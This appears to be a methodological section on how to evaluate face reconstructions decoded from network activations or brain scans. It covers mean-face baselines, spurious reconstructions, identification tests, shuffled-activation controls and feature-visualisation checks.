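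*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) used a similar task with 864 participants and more varied faces. It compared six networks with the same 16-layer design that had learned different tasks, such as identifying people, redrawing faces or recovering the parameters of a face model. On randomly chosen frontal faces, none of the networks predicted people's judgements significantly better than the others. The researchers then searched for pairs of faces on which the networks' activations implied different rankings, and on these pairs some networks predicted the judgements clearly better than others.

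The best network depended on the type of face. The network that recovered face-model parameters was among the best on faces drawn by the same model, and the network that had learned to identify people in photographs was the best overall on photorealistic faces. The most predictive layers also varied, from the middle of the network for frontal model faces to the late layers for photorealistic ones. Every network fell short of the noise ceiling set by disagreements between participants, so distance in a single layer cannot replace human judgments. A measure that agrees with people on random faces may still fail on reconstructions, because their errors may be quite unlike the differences between two randomly chosen people.

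### What the mean face already achieves

An error in the decoded parameters is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the 50 parameters are independent and each has a variance of one, the squared difference between two randomly chosen people averages 1 + 1 = 2 per parameter and 100 in total, a distance of about 10. The mean face is zero on every parameter, so its squared difference from a randomly chosen person averages 1 per parameter and 50 in total, a distance of about 7.1.

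| Face drawn | Average squared error | Approximate distance from the target | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person, chosen at random | 100 | 10 | −100% |
| Mean face | 50 | 7.1 | 0% |
| From a decoder that explains 10% of the variance | 45 | 6.7 | 10% |
| From a decoder that explains half the variance | 25 | 5 | 50% |

A decoder that receives no information about the image can still output the mean face, which is typically closer to the target than a random person's face is. If researchers report only that their reconstructions are closer to the targets than other people's faces are, they have not shown that the activations contributed anything.

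Halving the distance relative to a random face sounds impressive, but relative to the mean face it is a reduction of only 29%.

Real AAM parameters vary by different amounts. Suppose that, in a collection with many head angles and kinds of lighting, these two properties account for 80% of the total variance and differences between people account for the other 20%. A decoder that recovers angle and lighting perfectly, but nothing about the person, would then explain 80% of the variance, even though every picture it produces shows the average person, correctly turned and lit. The right baseline for such a collection is the mean face for the same head angle and lighting, which this decoder would only match.

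### Convincing pictures from meaningless data

Researchers who reconstruct images from brain scans have already run into this problem. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024), Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues re-examined two reconstruction methods. Both map scans to features that describe an image's appearance and content, then use a diffusion model to generate a picture from those features. The developers of one method had generated five pictures for each test image and shown the one that most resembled it.

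Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this with meaningless data. They shuffled the scan values of each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, among the test images, which destroyed any relation between the scans and the pictures people had seen. Choosing the best of five attempts still produced convincing results.

This was possible because the test collection covered only about 40 kinds of scene, such as giraffes, skiing and tennis, and many test images closely resembled training images. A method needed only to produce a typical picture of the right kind, which a few random attempts would sometimes do by chance. On another collection, whose test and training images came from different categories, the same methods produced realistic pictures that were much less accurate. They also turned simple geometric shapes into realistic scenes.

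A linear decoder contributes to the problem because everything it predicts is a mixture of its training examples. If y₁, y₂ and so on are the training faces' parameters, then apart from a constant, the decoded face has the form

p̂ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + …

where the activations for the new image determine the weights m. Thousands of varied faces can combine into any point in a space of 50 dimensions, so this need not restrict an AAM decoder. If the training set contained only two kinds of face, however, even random activations would produce something between or near those two. Shirakawa and colleagues call this "output dimension collapse".

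Pictures can also mislead people about networks. A feature visualisation is an image that a computer search has adjusted until it activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added a few units to an object-recognition network so that it responded normally to photographs but differently to images produced by such a search. They could then make the visualisations show anything they liked, including the *Mona Lisa*, while accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they gave all 512 units in a layer nearly the same visualisation without changing the accuracy.

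The experiment shows that a striking picture can be almost unrelated to how a network processes ordinary images. But nobody suggests that the face-recognition networks contained tricks like those in the experiment, and a reconstruction starts from the response to a real input instead of searching for an extreme one.

### Testing the decoded parameters

The most direct test is to compare the decoded and true values of each parameter for held-out identities. Explained variance is a good measure because a decoder that always predicts the mean face scores zero. Researchers should report it for each of the 50 parameters, since an average of 50% could mean that the decoder recovers all of them moderately well, or that it recovers 25 perfectly and the rest not at all.

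This test can show that a decoder has recovered lighting but not jaw width, which may not be obvious from a picture. It does not measure how noticeable each error is. It also uses the rendered face as the ground truth, so it cannot detect what the AAM left out.

### Identification among many faces

In an identification test, a computer compares the decoded face with a set of candidates and picks the closest. A decoder that always draws the mean face does no better than chance, because the computer picks the same candidate whoever the target is. The result depends heavily on the number of candidates. In *Reconstructing faces from fMRI patterns using deep generative neural networks*, VanRullen and Reddy (2019) scanned four people while each looked at about 8,000 faces, and fitted a linear map between the brain activity and 1,024 numbers from which a neural network could draw a face. They then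 decoded 20 new faces. The computer picked the true face 95.5% of the time when there was one other candidate, but 65% of the time when all 20 faces were candidates.

A decoder can reach even these scores while making large errors. The decoder in the earlier example, which explains only 10% of the variance in the 50 independent parameters, produces faces 6.7 units from their targets, hardly closer than the mean face. Across the 50 parameters, however, a decoded face correlates at about 0.32 with its target and at about zero with anyone else's face, give or take 0.14. Picking the candidate with the highest correlation would succeed about 95% of the time with two candidates and 64% with 20, almost exactly the scores in the brain-scanning experiment. Identification can succeed this often by combining weak clues from many parameters, even when the decoded faces are poor likenesses.

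(Picking the candidate at the shortest distance would succeed only about 76% of the time with two candidates. This decoder's estimates all lie near the mean face, so a typical-looking stranger is often closer to them than a distinctive target.)

The choice of candidates matters as much as their number. Shirakawa and colleagues give a formula for tests with two candidates in which the images fall into k groups of equal size. If the decoder can only guess within a group but chooses correctly with probability q between groups, then

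accuracy = 0.5 / k + (1 − 1/k) × q

With two groups and q = 1, the accuracy is 75%. The Multi-PIE images in the network study have 7 head angles and 10 kinds of lighting, which makes 70 groups. A decoder that recovered only the angle and lighting would score 99.3%, even if it could not tell one person from another. Using candidates who share the target's head angle and lighting, and preferably also sex and approximate age, fixes this problem.

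A much larger set of candidates can also expose a weak decoder. In one of the brain-scanning methods that Shirakawa and colleagues examined, the decoded features almost never identified the true image among 8,860 candidates. When they removed all training images of the same kind as the test image, the decoder often failed completely to identify the kind of scene, but it still frequently beat chance when choosing between two candidates.

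Dong and colleagues mention running identification tests with the predicted activations rather than the reconstructed faces, but they omitted the figures to save space.

### Matching by people

People can do the same test by choosing which of two faces a reconstruction resembles more. This catches errors that are obvious to a viewer but hardly affect the parameters, such as a slightly crooked mouth. The wrong face should be a close match, since close matches made the choice much harder in the monkey study. Several viewers should judge each test face because people's ability varies so much.

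Some trials should show the mean face in place of a reconstruction. Viewers will then probably choose whichever candidate looks more typical, and if they make the same choices with the real reconstructions, the reconstructions have given them no additional information. If the researchers also ask whether two pictures show the same person, they should report accuracy separately for matching and non-matching pairs. Fysh and Bindemann found no correlation between these two accuracies for photographs of the same people, and a viewer who called every pair a match would score 100% on matching pairs.

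A different test compares two methods to see which produces the better likeness. VanRullen and Reddy showed people each original face with two reconstructions, one from the neural network and one from a PCA of the pixels. The viewers preferred the neural network's reconstruction in 76.1% of 1,200 trials. This shows which reconstruction looked closer to the original, but even the closer one might not be good enough to identify anyone.

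### Shuffled activations

Shuffling the activations, so that the fitted decoder receives those for a different image, produces faces that are as varied and realistic as the real reconstructions but unrelated to their targets. For the decoder that explains half the variance, these faces have an average squared error of 50 + 25 = 75, which puts them about 8.7 units from their targets. The mean face is closer, so a decoder should have to beat it as well as the shuffled faces. Shuffling is most useful in tests with viewers, because it shows how often they mistake an unrelated but natural-looking face for the right one.

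The shuffled data used as a control must go through the same procedure as the real data, including any selection of the best examples or averaging of several attempts, as the experiment with random brain scans shows. Exchanging activations only among images with the same head angle and lighting makes the control stricter. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, recommend a similar comparison within categories for pictures reconstructed from what people imagine. They also list ten items that such studies should report, and none of the ten studies they checked reported every item in a form that readers could fully verify.

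If reconstructions from the real activations match the original faces better than reconstructions from shuffled activations do, the real activations carry some information about the faces. This comparison does not show how much information they carry, or whether it is a result of the network's training.

### Feeding the picture back into the network

Researchers can also give the reconstruction to the network and compare its activations with the original ones. Geirhos and colleagues designed a version of this check for feature visualisations. They scaled the similarity between activations at each layer so that two photographs of the same class, such as two cats, scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0. In an ordinary object-recognition network, visualisations scored close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers when compared with photographs of their own class. The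 similarity rose only in the last third.

For faces, a similarity score of 1 could represent two images of the same person, and 0 could represent images of different people. A good reconstruction might even score above 1 because it shares the original's head angle and lighting. Checking several layers can reveal a face that looks right to a viewer but produces quite different activations from the original, perhaps because the network is sensitive to small errors in the spacing of facial features.

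The check cannot detect errors in anything the network ignores. In the earlier example of a network that did not respond to skin lightness, a face with the right jaw and average skin would reproduce the original activations exactly, whatever the person's real skin tone. The method may also create some of the agreement itself, because inverting the encoding equation selects the face whose predicted activations fit best. A recognition system that helped to make a picture is likewise a poor test of it. Geirhos and colleagues regard their check as necessary but not sufficient, so a picture that passes it may still be unreliable.

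Brain-scanning work also has the opposite problem, in which a reconstruction can match the features the method tries to reproduce and still be a poor picture. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe images reconstructed from decoded features that looked very different from their targets. In a test with two candidates, the same features identified the correct target about 75% of the time, but comparing pixels gave results close to chance.

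### What the eye is still good for

Looking at the pictures remains a sensible first step. Shirakawa and colleagues recommend it before any measurement, provided the test images are varied. They could see without statistics that a realistic scene was a bad reconstruction of a geometric shape. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend feature visualisations for exploring a network, but not for confirming a claim about it.

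People are especially good at noticing faults that recur across many faces, so it helps to view targets and reconstructions in a large grid. The grid can show that the reconstructions all have nearly the same face, that heads turned to the left come out facing forward, or that every open mouth comes out closed. An average error would not identify these faults, and a single pair of pictures might not either. Placing the mean face for the same head angle and lighting next to each pair also helps, because it shows which features the decoder has changed.

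The grid should contain every test face or a random sample. The developers who first showed the best of five pictures for each test image later showed three of the five, chosen at random. If there is room for only a few faces, showing the best, a typical and the worst case by parameter error would give readers a fairer idea of the results than showing three good likenesses.
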